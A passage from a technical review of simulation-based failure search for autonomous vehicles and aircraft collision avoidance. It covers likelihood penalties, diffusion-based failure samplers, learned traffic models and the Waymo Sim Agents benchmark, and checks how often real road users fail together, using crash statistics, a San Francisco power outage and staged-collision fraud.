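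This happens because the limit must expand to include the same share of scenes. For normal variables, the permitted distance rises from about 13.4 to 18.8, a factor of 1.4, and the search can use all the extra distance on the few factors that matter. In traffic, a 95% limit allows a single driver to deviate by 1.96 standard deviations. If the tester adds nine independent drivers on a distant part of the road, a 95% limit allows the first driver to deviate by 4.3.

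Fixing the distance instead, as Breuer and colleagues recommend, removes the effect of irrelevant drivers, because the worst-case search leaves them at average. But the search can still combine the deviations of relevant drivers. Within a distance k, n independent drivers can reach a total deviation of k × √n. With k = 4, one driver can reach 4, while four together can reach 8, which is enough to cause the crash. The limit therefore permits a coordinated failure that no driver could cause alone within it.

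### The weight as a hidden limit

The fixed penalty for a safe run, α, also determines how unlikely a failure can be and still be worth finding. If the reward contains no term for miss distance, the best safe run has a total penalty of α, so a failure scores better only if its total penalty is less than α.

With α = 10, the independent four-driver failure would qualify, since its penalty is 8. The failure among accommodating drivers, with a penalty of 20, and the single normal driver's failure, with a penalty of 32, would not. Under a normal model, α is equivalent to a distance limit of √(2α), so α = 10 allows distances up to about 4.5, which is close to the limits that Breuer and colleagues explore.

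Published weights are much larger. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer give an example value of 10,000 for a controller that balances a pole on a cart. If the disturbances were normally distributed, this weight would allow a distance of about 141. Their aircraft example uses an infinite value, which allows any failure that the simulator can produce.

A small α can make the search find fewer failures, as in the truck tests. Testers also need to set α relative to the size of the scene and the units of the disturbances. A separate limit on distance or probability would make the choice more explicit, because testers would have to state how improbable a failure may be before running the search.

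### When the most likely failure is unusual

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer say the most likely failure is worth looking for because it can reveal a fault and because no other failure is more likely. But the probability of one exact failure can be a poor guide to how common that type of failure is, as in the example of the pilot's turn.

Suppose each of the four drivers is independently distracted in 1 scene out of 1,000, and that deviations have a standard deviation of 1 for an attentive driver and 5 for a distracted one. The likelihood penalty is 8.0 for the matched failure and 9.8 for a failure in which one driver deviates by 8, so a perfect search for the most likely failure would return the matched one.

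About 89% of failures would still involve at least one distracted driver. The chance that four attentive drivers cause a crash is about 3.2 in 100,000, compared with about 26 in 100,000 for a crash involving exactly one distracted driver. The model spreads a distracted driver's possible deviations over a wide range, so no single deviation has a high density, but together they are much more probable than the squeeze.

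The result also depends on how often drivers are distracted, which testers may find hard to estimate. If drivers are distracted in 1 scene out of 100, the single deviation has a penalty of 7.5 and becomes more likely than the squeeze. A modest error in the estimated rate could change the reported failure from a coordinated one to a single driver's mistake.

With many variables, the most likely failure can also look unnatural. Suppose the simulator sets the behaviour of four drivers at 50 time steps, which gives 200 quantities, and a crash depends on a single weighted sum of them. The most likely failure includes only the variation needed to bring that sum to the value that causes a crash. Real failures would also include the usual small variations in the other 199 directions, which add about 100 to the penalty, give or take 10. The best-scoring scene would therefore show drivers moving more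 regularly than real drivers do.

Search algorithms may also miss the most likely failure. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, found collisions between a car and a pedestrian with several versions of the method. In one comparison, the final rewards were −745.6, −794.6 and −819.9. By their formula, these rewards are sums of log-probabilities, so the most likely of the three collisions was about 10³² times as likely as the least likely. They wanted to find collisions using few simulation steps, so there was little reason to continue each run until it reached the most likely one.

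Settings unrelated to traffic can matter as much as the penalty. When Warner and colleagues tuned their search on the commercial truck system, they varied the batch size, which is the number of past examples the algorithm uses for each learning update. The average log-probability of the noise was about −4,015 with a batch size of 16 and −7,250 with a batch size of 256. They also found that the search pushed the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position to the right before a collision, although only a leftward error was needed. A failure can therefore include details that look coordinated but contribute nothing to the crash, and that a perfect search would have removed.

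### Sampling the whole range of failures

Instead of looking for one failure, a tester can try to draw many from the failure distribution, which is the original probability model restricted to scenes that fail:

p(x | failure) = p(x) / P(failure) if x fails, and 0 otherwise

In the example with distracted drivers, a perfect sampler would return about 89 failures with a distracted driver for every 11 without one. The tester would then see how the squeeze happens and that it accounts for only a small share of failures.

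Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train a diffusion model to generate disturbances that cause failures. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. Their method, DiFS, draws disturbances from the original model p(x), simulates them and measures how close each run came to failure. It keeps the runs that came closest, between 30% and 50% of them in the tests, and trains the diffusion model on their disturbances. The diffusion model then generates new disturbances, and the process repeats until enough of them cause failures.

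Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on five problems with between 2 and 1,200 variables, including a pendulum that can fall to the left or the right, where a good sampler should return both failures. They report that DiFS matched the true range of failures better than adaptive stress testing and a method that fits two bell curves. For a simulated lunar lander, estimating the failure rate by plain random sampling took two billion runs and 520 days of computing time, while DiFS used 100,000 runs.

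A newer method, DiffTilt, changes the original distribution gradually. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, multiply the probability of each scene by a factor that grows with a score S, where a high score means that the scene is close to failure:

tilted probability = p(x) × exp(β × S(x)) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0 the sampler draws from the original distribution, and larger values of β produce more failures. Khandait and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions with the same average score, the tilted one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their model covers both the environment and the tested system's response, so tilting can make a rare situation and a rare response more frequent at the same time.

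For the four independent normal drivers, with the total deviation as the score and β = 2, the formula gives each driver an average deviation of 2. The drivers remain independent, and the divergence from ordinary traffic is 8, the same as the penalty for the most likely failure. So the least distorting way to reach an average total of 8 is to make every driver a little more aggressive, with no signal or plan between them. With independent Student's t distributions, Z is infinite for any positive β, so the tilted distribution does not exist unless the tester caps the score. A method that works well for ordinary variation may therefore need changes before it can represent distraction.

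Samplers can also miss rare kinds of failure. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes an attempt to train one model on collisions with vehicles from all four branches of an intersection. Failures involving vehicles from the north were much more frequent and soon dominated the training data, so the model missed those from the other branches. A sampler could similarly miss a rare fault that needs three aircraft or three cars, even if it were the one a developer most needed to fix.

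The samplers also inherit every error in p(x). If p(x) treats drivers as independent when real drivers give way to each other, DiFS will return too many squeezes, and more samples will not correct the proportion. Warner and colleagues modelled the truck's sensor errors as independent and normal, with a standard deviation that grows with distance. They intended this as an upper bound, so that a sensor that meets the specification should do no worse, and did not try to measure the real errors. The bound is a sensible way to test against a requirement, but the resulting likelihoods are not estimates of how often a failure would happen on the road.

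Most of these studies vary sensor errors or physical forces, and none samples the behaviour of several drivers. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), for example, adds normally distributed errors to the tested car's view of one other vehicle at an intersection. The calculations above suggest that if a study did sample several drivers, its results would depend heavily on how the model represents their lapses and their reactions to each other.

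## Do behaviour models capture how agents act together?

Testers set the probabilities in a failure search by hand or learn them from recorded traffic. Recent learned models reproduce much ordinary interaction, such as one driver slowing down for another. But many still predict each agent separately, and recordings contain very few of the rare combinations of actions that a failure search looks for.

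### Hand-set noise and radar records

When testers set noise by hand, they choose an average and a standard deviation for each disturbance, as Warner and colleagues did for the truck's sensor errors. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, note that the standard form of adaptive stress testing assumes independent disturbances. A tester could add correlations between drivers, but would need a value for every pair, which means 28 values for eight vehicles with one quantity each.

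Aircraft testers have a better source for encounters between two aircraft, a model based on radar data. Lee and colleagues used it to set the starting positions in their two-aircraft encounters. For three aircraft, Lee and colleagues picked starting positions at random from a range, with every value equally likely, and it was these encounters that exposed the coordination flaw in ACAS X.

### Two cars at a crossing

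Driving researchers have far more data on interaction, but a model can still fail to capture it. Suppose two cars, A and B, reach a crossing at the same moment. In recorded traffic, one almost always goes while the other waits, and each is equally likely to go first. A model that predicts the cars separately learns that each goes about half the time. If a simulator draws the two predictions independently, it produces the mix of outcomes in the last column. The numbers are invented for illustration.

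| Outcome | Recorded traffic | Separate predictions |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B waits | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| B goes, A waits | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| Both wait | 0.9% | 25.4% |
| Both go | 0.1% | 24.6% |

Both predictions are exactly right for each car alone, but combining them makes the dangerous outcome 246 times too likely. A likelihood penalty based on them would be 1.4 points for sending both cars into the crossing, when it should be 6.9.

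A simulator can recover much of the lost dependence by updating its predictions as the cars move. Suppose that, while neither car has moved, each has a probability p of starting in the next time step, and that a car stays put once it observes the other moving. The probability that both start in the same step, given that at least one does, is

p² / (1 − (1 − p)²) = p / (2 − p)

With steps of a tenth of a second and p = 0.1, both cars start together in about 5% of cases, and each can still brake at the next step. If each car commits to its plan for half a second, p rises to 0.41 and both start together in about 26% of cases, which is no better than separate predictions.

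Frequent updates don't help when drivers react to the same event and that event isn't in the model's input. If debris makes three drivers brake at once, a model given only their positions and the map will treat their first reactions as unrelated. In centralised simulation, as Rahmani and colleagues use the term, one learned model produces the next states of all agents. Such a model could in principle learn that several drivers sometimes brake together for no visible reason, if the recordings contain enough cases.

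### What the realism scores measure

The best-known comparison of such models is the Sim Agents Challenge, run by the automated-car company Waymo. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain why the two usual kinds of simulated traffic are inadequate. Cars that replay recorded paths seem too aggressive because they never react to the tested car, while simple rule-based drivers are too accommodating.

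Entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 agents. For each agent, the organisers use the simulations to make histograms of quantities such as speed and distance to the nearest object. They calculate how probable the recording is under those histograms and combine the results into one score. Even a perfect copy of the recording does not score 1, because the histograms pool all the time steps.

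In the 2023 results, the best entry came close to that copy on some measures of single-vehicle motion and fell far short on interaction:

| Measure | Best 2023 entry | Copy of the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Angular acceleration | 0.481 | 0.489 |
| Speed | 0.443 | 0.561 |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.382 | 0.971 |
| Collisions | 0.451 | 0.999 |
| Combined score | 0.517 | 0.765 |

All the entries modelled each agent from its own point of view instead of sampling the scene as a whole, and most built on methods for predicting single vehicles. Several also did better when they updated their plans less often. One of Montali and colleagues' baselines scored 0.365 when it planned ten times a second and 0.472 when it planned twice a second. They link this to training, in which the models learned to predict fixed recordings and never had to recover from their own errors. The crossing example suggests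 a drawback of the slower rate, since each car then acts for half a second on old information about the others.

Scores have since risen, but Waymo has changed the measures, so the new figures are not comparable with those from 2023. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. *AutoWorld* (2026), which learns only by imitating recordings, reports 0.7865, just ahead of 0.7857 for *RLFTSim* (2026), which used the realism score itself as a training reward. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) presents a model that testers can steer, and it scored 0.7145. The researchers observe that models without such controls dominate the top of the leaderboard. A search for failures needs to steer the traffic, so the most realistic simulators may not be the easiest to use for it.

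These models are probably close to the highest score the benchmark allows. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, found a maximum of 0.820 on a set of scenes without collisions or off-road driving, while a random policy scored 0.454. Part of the remaining gap may be noise. In 5,000 scenes from Waymo's training data, 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision, and Cornelisse considers almost all of these to be labelling errors. A simulated policy that copied the recordings exactly but never collided or left the road scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

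The score is also a weak test of whether several drivers act together too often. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page states that the evaluation estimates likelihoods for each object at each step. The score would penalise the impossible crossing because the cars collide, but the three vehicles in the boxed-in scene need not touch each other. Suppose this squeeze should occur in one simulated future in a million, and a simulator produces it 100 times too often. The test set has 44,920 scenes, which give about 1.4 million simulated futures. The squeeze would appear in about 144 of them instead of one or two, and 144 is far too few to affect the score.

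*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a second evaluation that covers all moving agents, because the challenge scores only selected ones. It reports collisions, off-road driving and traffic violations for whole scenes as well as for individual agents. A scene-level collision rate would show the crossing error more clearly, but would still miss a squeeze in which the surrounding cars drive legally and never touch.

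### Choosing attackers together and predicting them apart

Methods that generate dangerous scenes often combine a joint choice with separate predictions. In LLM-attacker, Mei and colleagues ask a language model to write a function that picks the attackers from the surrounding vehicles. They simulate the resulting attacks and give the success rate to the language model, which suggests changes and rewrites the function. The process runs for eight rounds, with up to 11 versions of the function in each.

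When a scene has two attackers, the success rate depends on both, so this feedback can favour vehicles that work well as a pair. With two attackers against the replayed car, the method had a success rate of 90.42%, compared with 76.25% when the attackers were the two vehicles with the shortest time to collision and 38.96% when they were chosen at random.

In the next step, a forecasting model supplies possible paths and probabilities for each attacker. Mei and colleagues treat the vehicles' futures as independent, so two attackers both driving into the junction would score about as high under their objective as in the last column of the crossing table.

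The scenes were still useful for training. A driving policy trained on a mixture of recorded scenes and scenes with two attackers crashed in 8.81% of ordinary test scenes, compared with 13.28% after training with one attacker and 22.61% after training on recordings alone. Scenes in which agents act together unrealistically can teach a car to keep more distance, but they can't show how often it will need that distance on the road.

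*Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) first chooses the time, angle and speed of a collision between the tested car and one adversary, then uses a learned model to work backwards to a path that could have led there. Rules reject paths with impossible turns and paths where the adversary barely moves and waits for the tested car. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths at first, but an optional second pass runs the model forwards so that they can react to the adversary.

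The second pass reduced the adversary's collisions with other traffic only slightly, from 39.1% to 37.3% of cases in a comparison on 500 recorded scenes. It also made the adversary's speeds and accelerations less like those in real driving. On a scale where zero means identical, the difference rose from 0.142 to 0.188 for speed and from 0.435 to 0.534 for acceleration.

In Adv-BMT's second pass, the tested car and the adversary keep their paths, so no reaction by a third driver can prevent the crash. A nearby driver can brake and open an escape route, but the tested car won't take it. Adv-BMT therefore models how traffic responds to an attack, but not how that response changes the outcome.

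### Generating the whole scene

Some newer models generate every vehicle's path together. *RADE* (2025) learns a single probability distribution over the paths of all vehicles, given a chosen risk level between 0 and 1. At higher risk levels, the model should produce more near-crashes while keeping the traffic statistically realistic. In the crossing example, a model like this can learn that one car waits when the other goes, because each sample includes both paths.

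*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) likewise jointly learns the future paths of the tested car and its neighbours. It uses one diffusion model both to plan the car's driving and to create dangerous highway scenes, such as cut-ins and sudden braking.

If a model predicts the tested car along with the others and samples several seconds at once, a neighbour's path can depend on what the tested car does later in the sample, which a real neighbour would not know. The real tested system may also act differently from the prediction. Waymo's challenge avoids this by requiring the surrounding traffic at each step to depend only on what has already happened, so that the same traffic model could work with a new version of the automated car. *RADE* reduces the problem by generating the scene in short stages, but the stages must be short compared with drivers' reaction times.

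Some models capture the dependence between agents in only one direction. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) places one adversary in a starting scene. Driving data has no labels for adversaries, so during training the method treats a random vehicle from each scene as the adversary. The adversary's position depends on all the other vehicles, but their positions do not depend on the adversary. This keeps the rest of the traffic ordinary but leaves out any effect the adversary has on it.

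### How a learned model limits the search

One way to limit a search with a learned model is to choose only among paths the model has proposed, as LLM-attacker does. This rules out motions that are impossible under the model, but the search can still combine the vehicles' paths freely. With KG-ASG's 32 candidate paths per vehicle, for example, three vehicles have 32,768 possible combinations.

Another way is to search a compressed description of the scene. Ding (2023), in *Critical Scenario Generation for Developing Trustworthy Autonomy*, describes an autoencoder, in which one network reduces a scene to a short code and another rebuilds the scene from it. In one of his methods, the networks learn from both ordinary and collision data, and moving the code from an ordinary scene's towards a collision's makes the scene more dangerous. Keeping the code near those of real scenes should keep the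 result realistic.

A limit on the code's size can fail at the crossing. Suppose the code is a single number, −1 when A goes first and +1 when B does. The value 0 lies between these two ordinary codes, but the second network may turn it into a scene in which both cars creep into the junction together. The limit would still allow 0, which it treats as the most typical value.

Guided diffusion makes the adjustment while the model turns noise into a scene. At each step, the scene moves in the direction

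∇ log p(x) + λ × ∇S(x)

The first term moves the scene x towards recorded traffic, and the second moves it towards a higher danger score S. The tester sets the second term's weight, λ. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary traffic, while a large λ can push the scene into regions where the model had no training data. In the ideal case, the guided process samples from a tilted distribution like that of DiffTilt. *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (2025) applies the same kind of guidance to compressed codes.

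*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) reports that stronger guidance shortens times to collision and raises the tested car's average acceleration and jerk. The researchers consider the rates of off-road driving and physically impossible motion acceptable. These checks assess each vehicle separately, so they can't establish whether the vehicles' actions fit together.

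### From one driver's habits to one changed driver

An earlier paper, *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2024), included a learned model of human driving in the adversary's reward. The researchers first trained a network to imitate human drivers on a US highway and at an intersection, until a second network could no longer distinguish the imitation from recorded driving. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary, rewarding it for approaching and hitting the tested car and, to a smaller degree, for choosing actions similar to those of the imitation model.

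Over 2,000 simulated runs, the tested car crashed in 42.17% with this reward and in 62.84% without it. The adversary's accelerations ranged from −4.94 to 6.25 metres per second squared with the reward, from −6.69 to 10.58 without it, and from −3.09 to 2.08 in normal simulated traffic. The reward made the adversary's driving less extreme, though it remained much harsher than normal.

Hao and colleagues also report gains of 44% on the highway data and 1% at the intersection, but these depend on how they weight naturalness against danger. The table gives their two scores, and higher is better for both.

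| Data | Method | Naturalness | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | With the human-driving reward | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Highway | Without it | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Intersection | With the human-driving reward | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Intersection | Without it | 0.56 | 0.90 |

With equal weights, the highway gain would be about 43%, but the intersection result would be about 12% worse than without the reward. Drivers depend on each other most at intersections, and the imitation model had little chance to learn about that because the surrounding vehicles in its training followed recorded paths and did not respond to it. Like Wachi's personal reward, the human-driving reward scores one driver at a time and would not stop several adversaries from coordinating their timing.

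*CounterScene* (2026) uses a model of the scene, identifies the vehicle whose cautious behaviour prevents a crash, and removes that caution. It leaves the other vehicles as the model would generate them. Over the last few seconds of a ten-second simulation, the tested car collided in 22.7% of cases, compared with 12.3% for the closest earlier method. Two methods that disturb the scene more broadly reached 15.3% and 13.3%. Their vehicles also strayed further from the recorded paths, by more than 2.7 metres on average, compared with 1.877 metres for *CounterScene*.

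Part of that difference comes from the design, since a method that changes one vehicle will keep the others closer to their recorded paths. Distance from the recording also measures how far a scene departs from the one event that was recorded, not how unlikely the scene is. Like other tests with a single adversary, *CounterScene* can miss a fault that appears only when two drivers behave unusually.

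### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

A model that is accurate on average can still mislead a search, because the search favours scenes whose probability the model overestimates. Suppose a search compares 10,000 failing scenes that are all equally rare in reality, and the model's error in each log-probability is random, with a standard deviation of 1. The search returns the scene with the highest score, which is the one the model overestimates most. The expected error for that scene is about 3.9, which makes it look roughly 47 times too probable. The factor would be about 12 with 100 scenes and about 130 with a million. More computing time lets the search compare more scenes, so it gets better at finding the model's errors as well as the system's.

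The errors are probably largest for combinations of drivers, because the data is scarcest there. Waymo's motion dataset has 486,995 training scenes. If a manoeuvre occurs in one scene out of 100, about 4,870 scenes contain it. If three such manoeuvres by different drivers occur independently, a given pair appears together in about 49 scenes, and all three in fewer than one. The number of separate examples is even smaller, because the scenes are overlapping cuts from 103,354 longer recordings. A model that generates the whole scene has the right structure to learn the squeeze, but it has almost no examples, so it must extrapolate.

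If sparse data doubled the standard deviation of the errors, the scene selected from 10,000 would look about 2,200 times too probable instead of 47 times. Even a model that represents how drivers give way to each other has to guess how strongly their actions depend on each other in situations that nobody recorded.

Behaviour models have particular trouble with crashes. Montali and colleagues note that the Waymo data has few examples of rare, dangerous driving, and that several entrants deliberately removed collisions from their simulations. They warn that this removes events that do happen, such as a distracted driver hitting another car. The false collisions that Cornelisse found can have the opposite effect, teaching a model that vehicles sometimes overlap for no reason. Both problems distort the part of the model that a search rewarded for crashes will explore.

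More crash data would help, and Montali and colleagues suggest collecting more data on close calls or generating difficult starting scenes. Generated scenes can test whether a simulator behaves sensibly in difficult situations, but they can't show how often those situations really occur.

### Asking people which states are dangerous

Du and Driggs-Campbell consider cases where writing down a joint distribution may be infeasible. Their search controls the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car on a simulated three-lane highway. Each vehicle can change lane to either side, speed up, brake or do nothing, so there are 5⁸ = 390,625 joint actions at every step. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't suit these discrete choices, because the difference between a lane change and braking can't be measured in standard deviations.

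They replace the likelihood with human judgement. People label recorded moments of simulated driving as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learns to predict the labels from the vehicles' actions and what the tested car observes. The network gives an average prediction of danger μ and a variance σ², which measures how uncertain it is. Before the run ends, each step earns

(1 − σ²) × β × μ + σ² × h

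Here β sets the weight of the human judgement, and h is a simple measure based on the gap to the car ahead. When the network is uncertain, the search relies more on h. A run that reaches the time limit without a failure scores minus infinity.

The researchers checked the failures with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving. In one of two starting situations, the tested car broke the rules in a median of 21% of moments with the simple measure alone and 32% with human judgement. The method therefore finds failures in which the car breaks the rules more of the time, which may be more useful to a developer than a sudden unavoidable crash.

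But the labels record whether a moment looks dangerous, and the reward has no term for whether real drivers would produce it. A van beside the tested car and another vehicle close behind would probably be labelled highly dangerous, so the search would be rewarded for creating that squeeze and not penalised if the coordination were unrealistic. Labelling whether the drivers' actions are plausible in combination would address this more directly, but labellers would have to judge combinations they have rarely or never seen on the road.

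## How often real agents fail together

Critics of joint control assume that real road users do not coordinate their actions the way a single search can coordinate simulated ones. Crash statistics and incident reports provide a partial check on this assumption. Real agents sometimes fail together by coincidence, because of a shared cause or because somebody planned it, and each case calls for a different kind of search.

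### How many vehicles collide

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that police reported 6.14 million crashes in 2023. The table's counts come from NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*. The last column is the total minus one-vehicle and two-vehicle crashes.

| Severity | One vehicle | Two vehicles | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 20,963 (55.7%) | 13,906 (36.9%) | 2,785 (7.4%) |
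| Injury | 499,440 (29.4%) | 1,030,087 (60.7%) | 167,725 (9.9%) |
| Property damage only | 1,271,111 (28.9%) | 2,954,274 (67.1%) | 178,068 (4.0%) |
| All crashes | 1,791,514 (29.2%) | 3,998,267 (65.1%) | 348,578 (5.7%) |

Few crashes involve three or more vehicles. NHTSA's vehicle totals imply that crashes in the last column involved an average of 3.2 vehicles, so at least 79% of them involved exactly three, and at most 1.2% of all crashes involved four or more. This fits Wachi's assumption that most accidents involve few cars. The shares are probably still about right, since NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports that the total number of crashes rose by only 0.7%.

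US vehicles covered about 3.25 trillion miles in 2023, and a vehicle was in a reported crash involving three or more vehicles about once every 2.9 million miles. At that rate, vehicles in a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would be involved in such crashes about 34 times a year.

The Hong Kong Transport Department's *Road traffic accidents by number of vehicles involved and severity 2024* groups accidents by vehicle count up to "five or more", which allows a rough check on whether vehicles join a crash independently. Of the 18,354 accidents, 6.9% involved three or more vehicles. Of the accidents with at least two vehicles, 11% had a third. Of those with at least three, 23% had a fourth, and of those with at least four, 30% had a fifth.

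If each additional vehicle had the same chance of joining an accident, these percentages would be about equal. They probably rise because larger accidents tend to happen in dense or fast traffic, where the first collision also puts an obstacle in front of the next driver. The last percentage is based on only 90 accidents, but the pattern suggests that drivers' failures are linked even when nobody plans them.

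### Contributors that the counts miss

These statistics count vehicles that collided, which is different from the number that helped cause the crash. NHTSA's *2012 FARS/NASS GES Coding Manual* (2012) refers to identifying "contact vehicles" in a list of changes under its entry for the number of vehicles.

If the automated car in the boxed-in scene hits only the car ahead, the statistics record a two-vehicle crash. The van that blocked the lane and the car that followed too closely are not counted. In other crashes, the count can overstate how many drivers made mistakes. If one driver looks away and five cars in a queue run into each other, the count is five although one mistake started the crash.

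TxDOT's *Count of Units in Crashes by Unit Description 2025* (2026), from the Texas transport department, lists some of the missing vehicles as "non-contact", which presumably means a vehicle or person that played a part without touching anyone. It counts 2,492 non-contact units and 1,032,451 motor vehicles, or about one for every 414. In fatal crashes the ratio is higher, at 32 to 5,759, or about one for every 180. Police can list such a vehicle only if somebody noticed it and it seemed relevant, so the true numbers are probably larger, perhaps much larger.

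Counting vehicles also leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, whom a failure search may control. In 2023, 6,777 fatal US crashes began with a vehicle hitting a pedestrian and 1,145 with a vehicle hitting a cyclist. Each of these counts as a single-vehicle crash if no second vehicle crashed, even though it involved at least two parties.

The largest gap in the statistics is that they include only crashes. When vehicles box in another vehicle, somebody probably brakes or gives way in most cases, and nobody reports it. A low share of three-vehicle crashes could mean that drivers rarely box each other in, or that they often do but avoid a crash.

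### Coincidence

In the earlier illustration, independent drivers produce the squeeze once in a million periods of a few seconds. If each period lasts five seconds, a million periods is about 1,390 hours of driving, so a fleet of 1,000 cars, each on the road for ten hours a day, would meet the squeeze about seven times a day. If each manoeuvre had a chance of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the fleet would meet it about once every 139 days.

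The figures are invented, but they show why "no real population would do this" is too strong a claim about combinations of ordinary manoeuvres. A large fleet will meet many coincidences that an individual driver never sees. It won't meet all of them, because a coincidence becomes less likely as it requires more drivers or a narrower time window. The squeeze, for example, would be far rarer if it worked only when the three manoeuvres fell within the same half-second.

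Independent noise is the right way to represent this source. Each surrounding agent's disturbances have their own distribution, and the tester multiplies the probabilities. One search can still choose all the disturbances, because the product is lower for a crash that needs three unrelated lapses than for one that needs a single lapse of similar rarity.

### One cause, many agents

Drivers who never communicate can still act alike if they respond to the same thing. Fog shortens everybody's view at once, and low sun can blind a whole line of cars. Automated cars add other shared causes, because every car in a fleet may run the same software and rely on the same staff.

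A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed this kind of dependence. A substation fire left 130,000 homes and businesses without electricity (Fortune, 2025), and Waymo, which operates hundreds of robotaxis in the city, paused its service. Videos showed some of its cars stopping at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopping in the middle of an intersection, where drivers had to swerve around them.

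The cars had a rule to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but a car sometimes also sent a request to Waymo's staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the staff send advice rather than drive the car remotely, and that the car typically proceeds after receiving it.

Waymo reported, in an account reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a spike in requests. They piled up, some replies came late, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo eventually told the cars to pull over and park so it could return them to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. The 7,000 crossings are successes. We can't calculate a failure rate because we don't know how many cars stalled or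 even how many were on the road, which Fortune could not establish.

A simple queue shows how such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10, so each car gets its answer almost at once. If a blackout raises demand to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one will wait 15 minutes for an answer, even though every car is behaving exactly as it did the day before.

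A test of one car at a dark intersection would probably have missed this stoppage, because the car's request would have been answered quickly. Waymo described the checks as a precaution from its early deployment that had worked in smaller outages, and it began updating the fleet afterwards. A simulation that found the same stoppage would have given the company a flaw to fix, like the three-aircraft coordination flaw in ACAS X, where the matched behaviour also came partly from shared software.

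Agents that share software can also repeat the same mistake at different times. Hoodline (2026), citing Autoblog, reported that Waymo cars had allegedly passed stopped school buses at least 19 times before a software recall, and that more incidents followed. These were separate events, but if several cars around a tested vehicle run the same software, a single trigger could cause them all to make the same mistake at once.

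The matching search design gives the search one variable that affects everyone, such as visibility or a power cut, and lets each agent respond through its own behaviour model. For a shared cause u and three drivers' actions x₁, x₂ and x₃, the score is

log P(u) + log P(x₁ | u) + log P(x₂ | u) + log P(x₃ | u)

The search penalizes the rare cause only once, however many drivers it affects. Suppose fog is present in 1 scene out of 1,000, and each of three drivers independently brakes hard with a probability of 1/2 in fog and 1/100 otherwise. All three brake hard together in about 126 scenes per million. A tester who simply multiplied the drivers' overall probabilities of braking hard would expect about 1.2. This is the positive correlation discussed under the likelihood penalty, but here the simulator includes the cause explicitly, so an engineer can check whether fog really is that common.

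The design also limits the search, which can turn on the fog but is penalized for improbability if it chooses the exact moment at which each driver brakes. To reproduce the blackout, the simulator would also have to include the staff who answer the cars' requests, because the cars affected each other partly through the queue of requests.

### Planned coordination

Insurance fraud is the clearest case of drivers conspiring against another vehicle. The California Department of Insurance describes the "swoop and squat", in which one car swerves in front of a second, and the second brakes hard so that the victim hits it from behind. Dyer (1994), in *Staged Traffic Collisions and Automobile Insurance Fraud*, an article for police chiefs, says the scheme involves two or more suspect vehicles. The boxed-in scene is close to this, with a van added to block the side.

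A successful swoop and squat may be counted as an ordinary rear-end collision between two vehicles, because the first car doesn't have to touch anyone. The US had about 1.75 million rear-end crashes in 2023. The absence of large coordinated crashes from the totals is therefore not evidence that drivers never coordinate.

Prosecutors have pursued such schemes, but the cases do not show how often they occur. Claims Journal's *Authorities are taking aim at ‘swoop and squat’ accident scams* (2005) covers three rings in northern Virginia that cheated insurers out of more than $1 million, with about 20 people convicted or facing prosecution. The rings also used other tactics, and the article describes the swoop and squat as needing only one driver, who pulls in front and brakes, so it is unclear how many of the crashes involved two cars working together.

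More recent figures come from parties to lawsuits. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025), an opinion article, cites a suit in which a New York insurer of taxis and ride-hailing cars estimated that 60% to 70% of its ride-hailing claims were fraudulent. The insurer has an interest in a high estimate, and fraudulent claims include much more than staged crashes with several cars. Dyer's list of schemes, for example, includes collisions that never happened.

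People have also reportedly coordinated against a robotaxi fleet. Software engineer Riley Walz announced in October 2025 that he had gathered 50 people on a dead-end street in San Francisco and had them all order a Waymo at once. Bedigan (2025) reported that the stunt, which took place in July, shut down the service in the immediate area. Nobody got in, and each person paid a $5 charge, according to SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead-End SF Street in Prankster's DDOS Attack* (2025). These accounts rest largely on Walz's own posts.

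The people in this prank did no driving. Each order they placed was a normal use of the service, but placing them together caused the trouble. A search that controls only the nearby traffic would never find this failure, because the group attacked through the booking system.

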